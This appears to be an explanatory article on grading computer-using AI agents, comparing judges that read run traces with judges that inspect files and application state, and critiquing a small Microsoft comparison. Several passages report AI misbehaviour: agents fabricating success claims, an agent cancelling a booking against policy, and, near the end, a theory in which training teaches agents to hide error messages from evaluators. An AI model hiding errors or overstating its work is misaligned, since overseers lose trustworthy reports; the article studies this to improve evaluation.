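# Judging computer-using agents by their traces or by the files and application state they leave behind

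## What is the difference between judging a run and judging its results?

A computer-using agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and sometimes through typed commands. When a user asks for an expense claim or an edited spreadsheet, the agent opens the programs, clicks, types and eventually stops. An evaluator can then judge whether it did the job from the record of the run or from what the agent left behind, such as the finished spreadsheet or the new entry in the claims database. *CORPGEN*, a Microsoft paper (Jaye, Kumankumah et al., 2026), reported that verdicts based on results agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, against about 40% for verdicts based on the record, and suggested that standard evaluation may understate what agents achieve on long tasks.

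### The loop and its record

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the loop in which the agent works. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The program performs them in order, captures the updated screen and sends the image back to the model. This repeats until the model stops returning actions.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 369 desktop tasks in which an agent works through small actions. It can click at a pixel position, press a key combination, type, scroll or wait. It sees a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a text listing of the windows and buttons on the screen), or both. The run ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.

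The record of such a run is its trace, which many papers call a "trajectory". Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write it as the sequence *o*₁, (*r*₁, *a*₁), *o*₂, (*r*₂, *a*₂), …, *o*ₙ, where each *o* is what the agent observed at that step, each *a* is the action it took, and each *r* is the reasoning it gave for the action. Real traces often contain less than this. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, note that some agents, including OpenAI's Operator, do not provide their intermediate reasoning. Some actions also have no screenshot of their own. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes batches in which the model requests a click, some typing and then a screenshot in a single response, so one screenshot may be the only image for several actions.

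Traces have also become much longer. A long-horizon task is one that needs many dependent steps, from dozens to over a thousand, but authors use the term loosely. Jaye and colleagues apply it to single tasks of 10 to 20 steps, and reserve "multi-horizon" for sessions in which an agent manages 45 or more tasks over at least 500 to 1,500 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to the 2024 test set, contains 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per workflow. The comparable figures for the original tasks were roughly two minutes and 30 steps. Dependence between steps matters as much as their number, because an early mistake in a connected workflow can spoil all the later work that relies on it. The new benchmark therefore excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat something or combine unrelated tasks.

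### Four kinds of evidence

The trace consists of screenshots and the action log, which records clicks, keystrokes and commands, along with any reasoning or tool output that the developer's program saved. Artifacts are files or other products that the agent leaves behind outside the trace, such as a document or an exported image. Application state is what a program has stored, whether or not the screen shows it, such as a preference, a database record or a sent message. *OpenComputer* (2026), which pairs desktop applications with inspection programs, counts plugins, browsing history, bookmarks and file metadata as state that an evaluator can read.

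*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to export a presentation to the desktop as an image named res.png. The trace can show the export dialog and the click that confirmed it, but the image is outside the application's window. Someone has to find the file and open it to know that it exists and has the right content.

Who can inspect an agent's results depends on who controls the machine. Whoever ran the agent can save a trace and send it to anybody, even years later, but the files and application state stay where they are. In a sandbox, a closed test environment that usually runs on a virtual machine, the evaluator controls everything and can fetch the final spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Even there, getting the data can take some work. For a few tasks, Xie and colleagues used reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account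 information in the mail program Thunderbird.

The state a run leaves behind can also be available only briefly. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of older Windows workflows, takes a snapshot of the relevant state before and after each run, applies its checks and then discards the machine's changes. Anyone who later wants to regrade the run on something the snapshots do not cover has only the trace. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OSReward* that the large collections of old runs that researchers reuse also have no live environment left to inspect.

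On a live website, an outside evaluator usually cannot read the database. If an agent books a table, the evaluator may see a confirmation page, and perhaps an email if the account is theirs, but the reservation record belongs to the restaurant or its booking service. Researchers therefore build copies they can inspect. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) runs replicas of websites on the researchers' own servers and exposes their database tables for checking, and *OSWorld 2.0* hosts 31 services of its own, including email, banking and team chat. Copies cover a narrower range of websites because, as Xue and colleagues argue, full replicas of modern websites are hard to build.

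A company that runs an agent on its own systems can read its database, but it has no record of what the database should contain after each task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancels a reservation although the airline's policy forbids it. (This agent calls functions instead of clicking, but the grading problem is the same.) The benchmark specifies what the database should contain afterwards, so the run fails the comparison. A model that reads the conversation, which ends politely and smoothly, passes the run. A deployed service usually has only a check like the model's, based on the conversation.

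### Three kinds of grader

The oldest approach in this field is the checker script, a program written for one task that tests the final state by fixed rules. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks the browser's cookie store for any that remain. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different evaluation functions for their 369 tasks.

Sandboxed benchmarks still typically use scripts to check results. *OS-Omni* (2026), which spans desktop systems and phones, parses office documents and inspects application databases after the agent finishes. *OSWorld 2.0* tests the final state of each task against 27 checkpoints on average, and uses a model to judge 11.53% of the total score, on matters such as whether an email suits its context. But somebody has to write and debug the rules for each task, and *CUARewardBench* (2025) calls the cost prohibitive for large training sets.

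A trace judge is a model, normally a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, that decides from the trace alone whether a run succeeded. The evaluator gives it the instruction and some portion of the trace, and the size of that portion varies a good deal. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a protocol in which the judge receives the task, the agent's final answer and the last few screenshots. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still follows this protocol, using the last 15 screenshots. WebJudge, built by Xue and colleagues, instead lists the key requirements of the task, rates every screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then decides from the relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. They left out the agent's final answer because they found that it often contains made-up claims.

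Trace judges dominate on live websites, where scripts lack access and can break when a web address changes. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 tasks from an older collection, 47% could no longer be used as written or had outdated reference solutions. Their own benchmark, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, relies on people and WebJudge to judge runs. Training pipelines also use trace judges, because training produces far more runs than anyone can write scripts for. *WebGym* (2026), a training environment for web agents, includes a judge instructed to check every claim in the agent's answer against the screenshots and to expect fabrication.

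An artifact judge is a model that may open the produced files and, where it has access, query application state before it decides. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying contrast as one between passive judges, which work from fixed evidence, and active judges, which gather more. Shi and colleagues built an active judge that reads the instruction and the first and last screenshots, then lists the conditions that a successful run must satisfy. For each condition, it picks a tool, such as one that reads a configuration file or opens a document, checks the result, and tries another source if the evidence is ambiguous. It counts a condition as met only on explicit evidence. The score is the fraction of conditions met, and a score above 0.8 counts as success.

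Such a judge needs no script for each task, which makes it attractive for training. But it needs the environment to still exist, and some of its tools click through the interface or run commands, so the inspection can change the environment.

The categories overlap in practice. *CUA-Gym* (2026) vets new training tasks by scoring trial runs with both a program and a model that reads the final screenshot. The model's score is meant to catch faults that the program may miss, such as a chart with correct values but no axis labels. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a recent benchmark judge that examines files, screenshots, logs and actions together.

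### What depends on the verdict

The most visible use of these verdicts is the benchmark score that a developer quotes when it releases a model. Developers also use them in training. They may run an agent many times and train the next model on the runs that a grader accepts, or they may use the verdict directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and adjusts towards whatever scored well. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) assigns this reward with scripts that inspect the state of the environment when a run ends. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on the verdict of a model that reads the trace.

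Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that wrong verdicts corrupt both benchmarks and training data. In training, accepting a failed run teaches the agent to repeat the failure, while rejecting a successful run mostly wastes computing time. Lù and colleagues therefore rank judges by precision, the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded. On a benchmark, both mistakes matter because together they determine how far the measured success rate is from the true one.

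### Grading the grader

To find out how good a judge is, researchers compare its verdicts with reference labels, the verdicts they take as correct. These labels come from people or from checker scripts. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from the task, the action history and the screenshots. Labels made that way can show that a judge misread the trace, but they are unlikely to reveal what the trace left out. Shi and colleagues instead ran each task's checker script on the final state and used its output as the label.

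Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and truly succeeds at ten. A judge produces these verdicts (the counts are invented):

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge accepts | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement is the share of runs on which the judge and the reference give the same verdict, here (5 + 85) / 100, or 90%. Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the judge accepts, here 5 of 10, or 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of truly failed runs that the judge accepts, here 5 of 90, or about 6%.

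The 90% agreement does not show that the judge is good, because a judge that rejects every run without looking would also reach 90%. It would be right about all 90 failures and wrong about all ten successes, so its recall would be zero.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It asks how much of the possible improvement over chance a judge achieves:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge accepted the same number of runs at random. In the table, the judge accepts 10% of runs and 10% truly succeed, so *P*ₑ = 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. For the judge that rejects everything, *P*ₑ is 0.90 and κ is zero.

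Raw agreement also depends on the mix of successes and failures, even when the judge stays the same. If the judge in the table scored 90 successes and 90 failures with the same recall and false-positive rate, its agreement would fall from 90% to 72%. With 10 successes and 990 failures, it would rise to 94%. Two published agreement figures are therefore hard to compare unless both come with the share of runs that succeeded.

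Kappa also changes with the success rate. In that last case it drops to about 0.13, though the judge is no worse at recognising a success or a failure. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give two examples with 85% agreement, in which kappa is 0.70 when the outcomes are balanced and 0.32 when one outcome dominates. They treat this as a defect of kappa and recommend a different statistic. For computer-using agents, it is simpler to report recall, the false-positive rate and the success rate separately.

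On current benchmarks, agents commonly fail most tasks or pass most of them. The best configuration in *OSWorld 2.0*, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completes 20.6% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would agree with the reference 79.4% of the time. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the original short tasks, so a judge could reach 83.5% agreement there by accepting every run.

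## What did the Microsoft study find, and how firm is it?

The 90% and 40% figures come from one paragraph near the end of a paper mainly about how computer-using agents cope with dozens of office tasks at once. Jaye and colleagues built CORPGEN, a system meant to help agents do this. Their abstract does not mention the comparison of judges. They describe it in a short discussion section and in an appendix, which gives the sample size as 11 runs.

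### Forty-six office tasks in one session

For the main experiments, the researchers joined 46 office tasks from the original OSWorld into a single long assignment. Eleven of the tasks use Excel, nine use Word, seven use PowerPoint, and 19 use more than one application. An agent had up to six hours to complete them. The researchers also ran sessions with about 12, 23 and 35 of the tasks to see whether the share completed fell as the number of tasks grew. Because the assignment combines separate short tasks, its later steps do not necessarily depend on earlier ones.

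The researchers tested three agents, each with and without CORPGEN: UFO2, a desktop agent for Windows; OpenAI's computer-use-preview; and a hierarchical variant of the OpenAI agent. CORPGEN wraps an agent in what the researchers call a "digital employee", which plans the day and leaves the agent to operate the computer. It keeps several kinds of memory and condenses routine material when the working text grows too long. It skips a task after three failed attempts, and the task counts as a failure. Its experiential learning component stores successful runs and shows the agent similar ones later.

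The share of tasks completed was low throughout:

| Agent | About 12 tasks | About 23 | About 35 | All 46 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| UFO2 with CORPGEN | 8.3% | 17.4% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI agent | 16.7% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 8.7% |
| OpenAI agent with CORPGEN | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Hierarchical agent | 25.0% | 17.4% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| Hierarchical agent with CORPGEN | 25.0% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 17.4% |

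These percentages represent very few completed tasks. The best rate, 25%, is three tasks out of about 12, and the worst is two out of 46. The paper's headline result is that CORPGEN completed 15.2% of tasks (seven), compared with 4.3% (two) for UFO2 alone. According to the table's caption, that result is from sessions grouped by application. When all 46 tasks shared one session, UFO2 with CORPGEN completed four.

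The rates are also out of date, because the experiments used GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems and 15 simulated colleagues. To solve a workday, a model had to complete every required duty and do nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of them, so the best agents no longer have low completion rates over long sessions, although 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. The tasks differ from CORPGEN's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

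### How CORPGEN's own scores were graded

Jaye and colleagues compared the files that CORPGEN's agents produced with reference outputs, using fixed rules, and added an agent judge for "complex cases". They did not base the completion rates on a model's reading of screenshots, so the complaint about trace judges can't explain the low rates or show that the agents did better than the table suggests.

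OSWorld was already built for this kind of grading. *UFO2* (2025), which introduced the first of the three agents, tested it on 49 Windows tasks from OSWorld and kept the benchmark's handwritten checker scripts. Comparison with a reference file can also produce errors, such as rejecting a correct spreadsheet because its layout is unexpected. Jaye and colleagues do not say how many tasks went to the agent judge, or how often it overruled the comparison. However, any errors in the scores did not arise because the grader could see only the trace.

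The agent judge's feedback also supports experiential learning, the component with the largest gain in the paper, from four completed tasks to seven. If the judge accepted a failed run, CORPGEN could store it as an example for the agent to copy. So the researchers had a practical reason to care about the quality of their judges, beyond accurate scores.

### Eleven runs and two judges

The researchers report that artifact-based judgment agreed with human labels about 90% of the time, and trace-based judgment by a language model about 40%. They infer that evaluation by traces and screenshots alone "may systematically underestimate long-horizon agent performance", because visual information is not enough to establish whether a task was completed correctly. They call the experiments preliminary and "separate from CORPGEN", describe the comparison as a "methodological observation", and present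 the result as motivation for future work on evaluation.

The appendix describes the same comparison but does not repeat the percentages. The researchers sampled 11 runs from the office tasks and labelled each a success or failure themselves, based on the task specification and the files produced. One judge was a language model that read the trace and screenshots, and the other was an agent that inspected the files. The percentages are raw agreement, with no correction for chance.

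With 11 runs, "approximately 90%" must mean ten correct verdicts, and "approximately 40%" must mean four or five. The artifact judge's 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates compatible with the sample) runs from 59% to nearly 100%. The trace judge's runs from 11% to 69% with four correct verdicts, or from 17% to 77% with five. A coin toss would get four or fewer of 11 verdicts right about 27% of the time. The sample is too small to show whether the trace judge is worse than guessing or mediocre but useful.

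Since both judges apparently graded the same runs, a paired comparison is fairer than comparing their two intervals. The artifact judge was right on five or six more runs than the trace judge. An exact McNemar test, which uses only the runs where one judge was right and the other wrong, gives a probability of about 3% to 13% for a gap at least this large if the two judges were equally good. The value depends on whether the artifact judge's single mistake fell on a run that the trace judge got right. This is some evidence that the artifact judge was better, but it gives little basis for estimating how much better, or for expecting the 50-point difference to hold for other agents or tasks.

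The two judges also differed in how they worked, not only in what they could see. One was a language model reading a record, while the other was an agent that could presumably take several steps, open a file, and look again. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge and Zhao, 2024) proposed using agents to judge agents and tested the idea on 55 AI-development tasks with 365 requirements. The agent judge far outperformed an ordinary language-model judge and was as reliable as the study's human baseline. Some of the advantage in the Microsoft comparison may likewise come from using an agent as the judge. Separating the effect of the judge from the effect of the evidence would have required giving the same agent the trace in one condition and the files in another.

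*Auto-Eval Judge* (Bhonsle, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper that shares Jaye as an author, describes a judge that breaks a task into yes-or-no questions, searches the agent's log for evidence on each, and can call on tools to check it. This judge matched the human verdict on 61.9% of 42 runs of GAIA, a set of general questions that often need web research, and on 73.7% of 38 programming runs. A plain GPT-4o judge that saw only the agent's final output matched it on 57.1% and 63.2%. The judge with the log did better, and it was again the multi-step system. These were text tasks without screenshots, so the results do not contradict the CORPGEN figure, but they do make 40% look low for a judge that works from a record of the run, even by the standard of a year earlier.

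### Labels and missing details

The labels favour the artifact judge because the people who wrote them also looked at the output files, while the trace judge had to reach the same verdict from traces. Judging the files is mostly the right standard for an office task, since the user wants a correct document. But if an agent produced the right spreadsheet and deleted another file along the way, an annotator or judge that checked only the spreadsheet would count the run as a success. Xue and colleagues' annotators worked from traces, so they could miss errors that were visible only in the output files.

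The researchers labelled runs for a comparison they had designed. They do not say how many of them labelled each run, how often they disagreed, or whether they had seen the judges' verdicts first. With 11 runs, changing one label changes a judge's agreement by nine percentage points.

The trace judge used the same base model as the agent whose runs it graded. In the main experiments this was GPT-5.1, but Jaye and colleagues do not say which agent produced the 11 runs. Sharing a model is a possible weakness because if the agent misreads a dialog and concludes that it has saved a file, the judge may make the same mistake. Jaye and colleagues also do not state the artifact judge's base model or whether that judge could see the reference outputs. If it could, it had a large advantage unrelated to opening the agent's files.

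The paper also omits the prompts, the names of the 11 tasks and the number of screenshots the trace judge received. It is unclear whether the agents did these tasks one at a time or inside a long joined session, which matters especially for the inference about long-horizon work. The original OSWorld tasks are short, so if the agents did them separately, the comparison included no long runs. Even if the runs came from long sessions, the researchers report no matching figure for short ones, so they cannot show that length made the trace judge worse.

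Jaye and colleagues do not report how many successes trace judging wrongly rejected or how many failures it wrongly accepted, and an agreement rate does not show either number. This is the most important omission, because trace judging makes agents look worse than they are only if the first number is larger. They also do not report how many of the 11 runs succeeded.

### Two limitations that complicate the inference

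The paper's limitations section gives a reason to doubt the direction the researchers infer. They write that AI judges "tend to be overconfident when relying on limited traces", and that judging success requires access to application state and to the files produced. Overconfidence here more naturally means accepting a run because its trace looks fine, in which case trace judges would overstate what agents achieve, though it could also mean rejecting runs too firmly.

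Bhonsle and colleagues describe errors of this second kind. In one GAIA task, their judge accepted an incorrect answer because it relied on the agent's log. In other cases, it treated a passage from the agent's plan as proof that the agent had carried out the planned action. These examples show how a judge that relies on an agent's account of its work can be too lenient, but they don't establish what happened in the 11 office runs.

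The other limitation is that the trace judge may not have seen every screenshot. Vision models accept a limited number of images per request, and Jaye and colleagues say that this forced them to shorten traces during evaluation, but not whether it affected the 11 runs. If it did, the judge may have missed a decisive screenshot, such as one showing a wrong formula in a cell or a warning that the save had failed. Missing screenshots would then explain part of the gap, and a longer context or a better choice of screenshots might close that part without anyone opening a file.

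Removing frames from a trace is a different problem from the one the researchers emphasise, which is that some facts about a task never appear on the screen. They attribute the artifact judge's advantage to "reduced partial observability", meaning it had access to more of what determines success. That is plausible, but a trace with frames removed is also only partly observable. Giving the trace judge every image the agent had would show how much of its disadvantage remains.

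### How the qualifications disappeared

Microsoft Research's blog post *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* (26 February 2026) omits most of the paper's detail about the comparison and adds none. It says that the team evaluated CORPGEN on up to 46 tasks in a six-hour session, then gives the 90% and 40% figures as the last of three findings that "stood out". A reader would naturally assume that the figures came from the 46-task benchmark, but the paper describes them as preliminary, separate from CORPGEN, and based on 11 runs. Microsoft's publication record for the paper links only to the preprint and doesn't supply the missing information either.

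The post keeps "roughly" and says only that common evaluation approaches "may underestimate" agents, but it leaves out that the experiments were preliminary. Turner's *Microsoft Research Shows Agentic AI Multitasking Like Humans* follows the post closely and has the same omission. The Daily Pac's *Microsoft Research Introduces CORPGEN To Manage Multi Horizon Tasks* (2026), a repost of an article from the AI news site MarkTechPost, also leaves this out and gives the rates as 90% and 40% without marking them as approximate.

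The repost also extended the conclusion from evaluation methods that rely solely on traces to "current benchmarks" in general. This is wrong for OSWorld, the source of the 11 runs, because its scripts check the final state. The researchers' concern applies where a model scores a run by reading its trace, as often happens on live websites and in training.

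## Why can a trace fail to show whether a task was done?

Jaye and colleagues attribute the artifact judge's advantage to partial observability, meaning that what an observer sees does not determine the underlying state. For example, a program may display "Export complete" whether the file it wrote is correct or empty. If a successful run and a failed run produce identical traces ending on that screen, even a perfect reader of screenshots cannot tell them apart.

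### The limit on any trace judge

The full history of a run, including the final contents of every file and program, determines whether the agent did the task. The trace leaves out much of that history. Suppose two runs produce the same trace, but only one succeeds. A judge given only the trace has the same input for both, so if it follows a fixed rule, it gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one. A judge that chooses verdicts at random might be right about both, but only by luck.

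The cost of these collisions depends on how often each history occurs. Among all the runs that share a given trace, some fraction succeeded, written *P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*). A judge that accepts those runs is right that often, and one that rejects them is right for the remaining fraction, *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X*). The best policy is to pick the likelier outcome for each trace. Its average accuracy is

*E*[max(*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X*))]

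Statisticians call the gap between this figure and 100% the Bayes error rate. A larger model or a better prompt can bring a trace judge's accuracy closer to the limit but not above it.

Suppose that 100 runs leave indistinguishable traces, all ending on the same "Export complete" screen, but the exported file is correct in 70 runs and wrong or empty in the other 30. A judge that sees only the traces can do no better on average than accept every run, which gives 70 correct verdicts. Rejecting every run gives 30, and accepting 70% of the runs at random gives 58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A judge that opens the file can get all 100 right if it can tell a correct file from a wrong one.

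If the true success rate is 70%, the judge that accepts everything would report 100%, and the one that rejects everything would report zero. Missing evidence therefore limits accuracy, but whether the judge overestimates or underestimates success depends on what it assumes about the evidence it cannot see.

The formula also limits what partial observability can explain. The probabilities of success and failure add up to one, so they cannot both be below a half, and the best achievable accuracy is at least 50% even for a blank trace. The trace judge in the Microsoft comparison agreed with the labels on only four or five of 11 runs. Either accepting all 11 or rejecting all 11 would have matched at least six labels. Missing information could explain why a trace judge falls short of 90%, but a score of 40% also requires bad luck in a small sample or a judge that made poor use of the information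 it had, for instance by assuming failure whenever it lacked proof of success.

### Adding evidence and replacing it

A judge that has the artifacts as well as the trace can always ignore the artifacts and give the verdict it would have given without them. Its best achievable accuracy therefore cannot be lower. If *A* stands for what the judge finds in the files and application state, then

*E*[max(*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *A*), *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X*, *A*))] ≥ *E*[max(*P*(*Y* = 1 | *X*), *P*(*Y* = 0 | *X*))]

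Someone who has both the trace and the files can judge at least as well as someone who has only the trace, because they can ignore the files. This is a special case of a classic result in statistics. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision, however serious the different mistakes are, if somebody could imitate the poorer source by adding noise to the better one without knowing the truth. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a short proof, which uses the fact that anyone with the better evidence can degrade it and then apply any rule meant for the poorer evidence.

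Replacing the trace with the files carries no such guarantee. For questions with two possible answers, such as success or failure, Blackwell also proved the converse: if the trace can't be imitated by adding noise to the files, the trace is better evidence for some decision. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that the two-answer case can be settled by comparing the rates of the two kinds of error. Files are at least as good as traces for every purpose only if they allow a judge at least as high a recall at every false-positive rate. Each usually contains information the other lacks, so neither is likely to meet that condition across a varied set of tasks.

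Suppose a user tells an agent to ask for approval before it pays an invoice. The agent leaves the same correct payment record in each of 100 runs, but in 20 of them it pays without asking. A judge that reads only the record can match the correct verdict in at most 80% of runs on average, while one that reads the trace can reach 100%.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a milder case from an airline's customer service. An agent cancelled the two duplicate bookings a customer had picked out, and the benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state. The trace shows that the agent repeatedly broke a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, and that it never checked whether the cancellations had gone through. Few customers would call that a failed task, but whether it counts as one depends on *f*, the definition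 of success. If only the final state matters, full access to that state is enough to judge the task.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge called VAGEN that reads the trace first and inspects the machine if it is still unsure. Its accuracy fell by nearly three percentage points when it could no longer look back at earlier screenshots, so the trace remained useful even to a judge that could inspect the final state.

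Blackwell's guarantee also covers only judges that make the best possible use of their evidence. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) study decisions that someone else makes from the evidence by a fixed, possibly poor, rule. For rules that depend only on how probable each answer looks, they prove that extra information never hurts if and only if the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those probabilities, meaning that splitting one uncertain belief into several more definite ones never raises the average loss.

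True and relevant evidence can make a judge less accurate if the judge uses it carelessly. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeeded, and a judge that can't tell them apart rejects them all, making 20 mistakes. It then receives a list of the files on each machine. A file with the right name exists in 50 runs, including all 20 successes. The estimated chance of success is now 40% for those 50 runs and zero for the rest, so rejecting every run is still the best policy and still makes 20 mistakes. But a judge that takes the file's presence as proof of success accepts all 50 and makes 30 mistakes.

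Cui and colleagues found a small effect of this sort in existing trace judges. A judge given the agent's actions and written responses along with the screenshots assessed a weak agent's runs correctly 85.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for a judge given only the screenshots. They attribute the drop to false statements in the agent's own reasoning. But the difference is only about five runs in 361, and for a stronger agent the extra text raised accuracy by one point. Van Rooyen extends the theorem to decision-makers who must satisfy constraints such as fairness, but leaves to future work the computational limits that matter for a vision model that can process only a limited number of images.

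### What the screen hides

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce paper about an agent that works mainly through code, makes the most detailed case for checking more than the screen. It describes a screenshot as a lossy rendering of the program's state. Many states produce the same pixels, so even the best vision model cannot always recover the state from the image. If success depends on something the program did not draw, no method that uses only the screenshot can determine whether the task was done. Cui and colleagues call file-system changes, application configurations and background processes "latent environment states", and say that even human evaluators find tasks involving them hard to judge from the screen.

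The table gives an example of each main type. The formula case is Yang and colleagues' own, and the others are illustrations.

| Hidden matter | What the screen may show | What may be true |
|---|---|---|
| Unsaved edits | A spreadsheet with the corrected figures | The file on disk still has the old figures |
| Formulas | A total of 1,240 | The cell contains a sum, or just the typed number |
| Rows outside the view | A neatly completed first page | Rows further down, or hidden rows, are still blank |
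| Stored settings | A preferences page with the right option ticked | The program has not stored the choice |
| Exported files | "Export complete" | The file is empty or in the wrong folder |
| Background changes | An installer that has closed its window | The installation is still running or has failed |
| Stale displays | A web page that lists a booking | The airline has cancelled it since the page loaded |

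Formulas matter because a user who later changes an input will expect the total to change too. A typed total would stay at 1,240, even though it looks identical to a formula's result today.

An artifact judge can still reach the wrong verdict if it opens the wrong file. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The copy in the Downloads folder contained all 14, but the calendar program had stored only eight. A judge that opened the Downloads copy would have accepted the run. To judge it correctly, the judge had to find the calendar's own data.

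In *ProRe*, Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks a phone agent to take two photos. The screenshots do not show how many it took, though opening the gallery would, and Dai and colleagues say that even a person could not reliably judge the run from the screenshots alone. They add that systems often take screenshots at fixed intervals, so they can miss a change that appears and disappears between two images, though more frequent screenshots could catch it.

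For visual work, such as laying out a chart, access to the stored state may add little, so Yang and colleagues exclude image editing, layout and chart appearance from their argument. In principle the file is still enough, but the judge has to open it in the right program and look at the result instead of only reading the file as data.

### A judge that could read the state and still passed bad work

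StateAct also tests how much a judge gains from access alone. Its main agent uses commands, Python and a file editor, and calls a screen-operating helper when it needs one, as it did in 28 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, the main agent completed 26.9% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for the same model working from screenshots, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to about $7.80. A version with only a command line earned less partial credit than the screenshot agent, 45.9% compared with 54.8%. Yang and colleagues note that some programs do not expose their state to code.

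Those figures reflect both better ways of acting and better checking. The checking is done by a "finish gate", a separate judge that starts when the agent signals that it has finished. The judge receives the user's instruction and can run commands, read files and query web pages, but it is not given the agent's account of its work or the expected answers. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times. Without the gate, the system completed 25 tasks instead of 29.

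The gate judged success poorly. It gave final verdicts on 105 runs, 29 of which were full successes under the benchmark's grading. It accepted 28 of those, but it also accepted 68 of the 76 runs that fell short. Its verdicts therefore agreed with the benchmark's grading 34% of the time, a lower rate than the trace judge's in the Microsoft comparison, even though the gate could read the files. The figure is a little unfair to the gate because it covers only the verdicts given after the gate had sent 28 runs back for repair. A run also had to earn every point on the benchmark to count as a success.

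Yang and colleagues designed the gate to catch structural faults such as a missing file, an unsaved edit or the wrong folder, and they estimate that a structural check could have caught only 14 of the 68 wrongly accepted runs. Most of the others contained a wrong value or some other reasoning error. The gate relied on the same sources and interpretation as the agent, so it reached the same wrong answer. It had access to much more of *H* but was no better than the agent at computing *f*. A checker script does better on these errors because somebody has already written the right answer into it.

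The 100% in the export example therefore depends on the judge being able to recognise a correct file. A judge can easily spot an empty file, but noticing that a quarterly total leaves out a regional office may be as hard as doing the task.

### When the agent learns from the judge

So far the share of good files behind the "Export complete" screen has been fixed at 70%. That share can change during training, because the agent adapts to whatever the judge rewards. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of runs and the developer trains the model towards the behaviour they prefer.

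In their model, evaluators see only *g*(*h*), the observable part of a history *h*. They form a belief *B* about which histories could lie behind it and score the run by its average value under that belief:

*Ĝ*(*h*) = Σ *B*(*h*′ | *g*(*h*)) *G*(*h*′)

Here *G* is the true value of a history, and the sum is over every possible history *h*′. The evaluator overestimates the run when *Ĝ* is higher than *G* and underestimates it when *Ĝ* is lower. Standard training rewards *Ĝ*, so it favours runs that look good under the evaluator's beliefs.

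Lang and colleagues compare an agent that looks best to the evaluator but is not truly optimal with one that is truly optimal but does not look best. They prove that the first agent must cause more overestimation of its performance than the second, sacrifice real performance to avoid being underestimated, or both. They call these effects "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification". The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It does not require the agent to intend either effect.

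Their examples involve an agent installing software and an evaluator who reads a log of each command's output. In one, the agent can try to install Nvidia's CUDA package and divert any error messages away from the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the agent either skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors.

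The other example concerns NumPy, a Python package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An empty log could mean that the installation worked or that the agent never attempted it. If the evaluator trusts empty logs, the agent skips the installation. If not, it turns on detailed logging to prove that it did the work, which the evaluator would rather not read. The same evidence can lead to either problem, depending on the evaluator's assumptions. In small simulations, the agent switched between these behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted.

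In the export example, the theorem means the 70% may not last. A judge that accepts every "Export complete" screen gives the agent no reason to get the file right. If exporting an empty file takes fewer steps, training could make empty files more common, which would change the best accuracy a trace judge can achieve.

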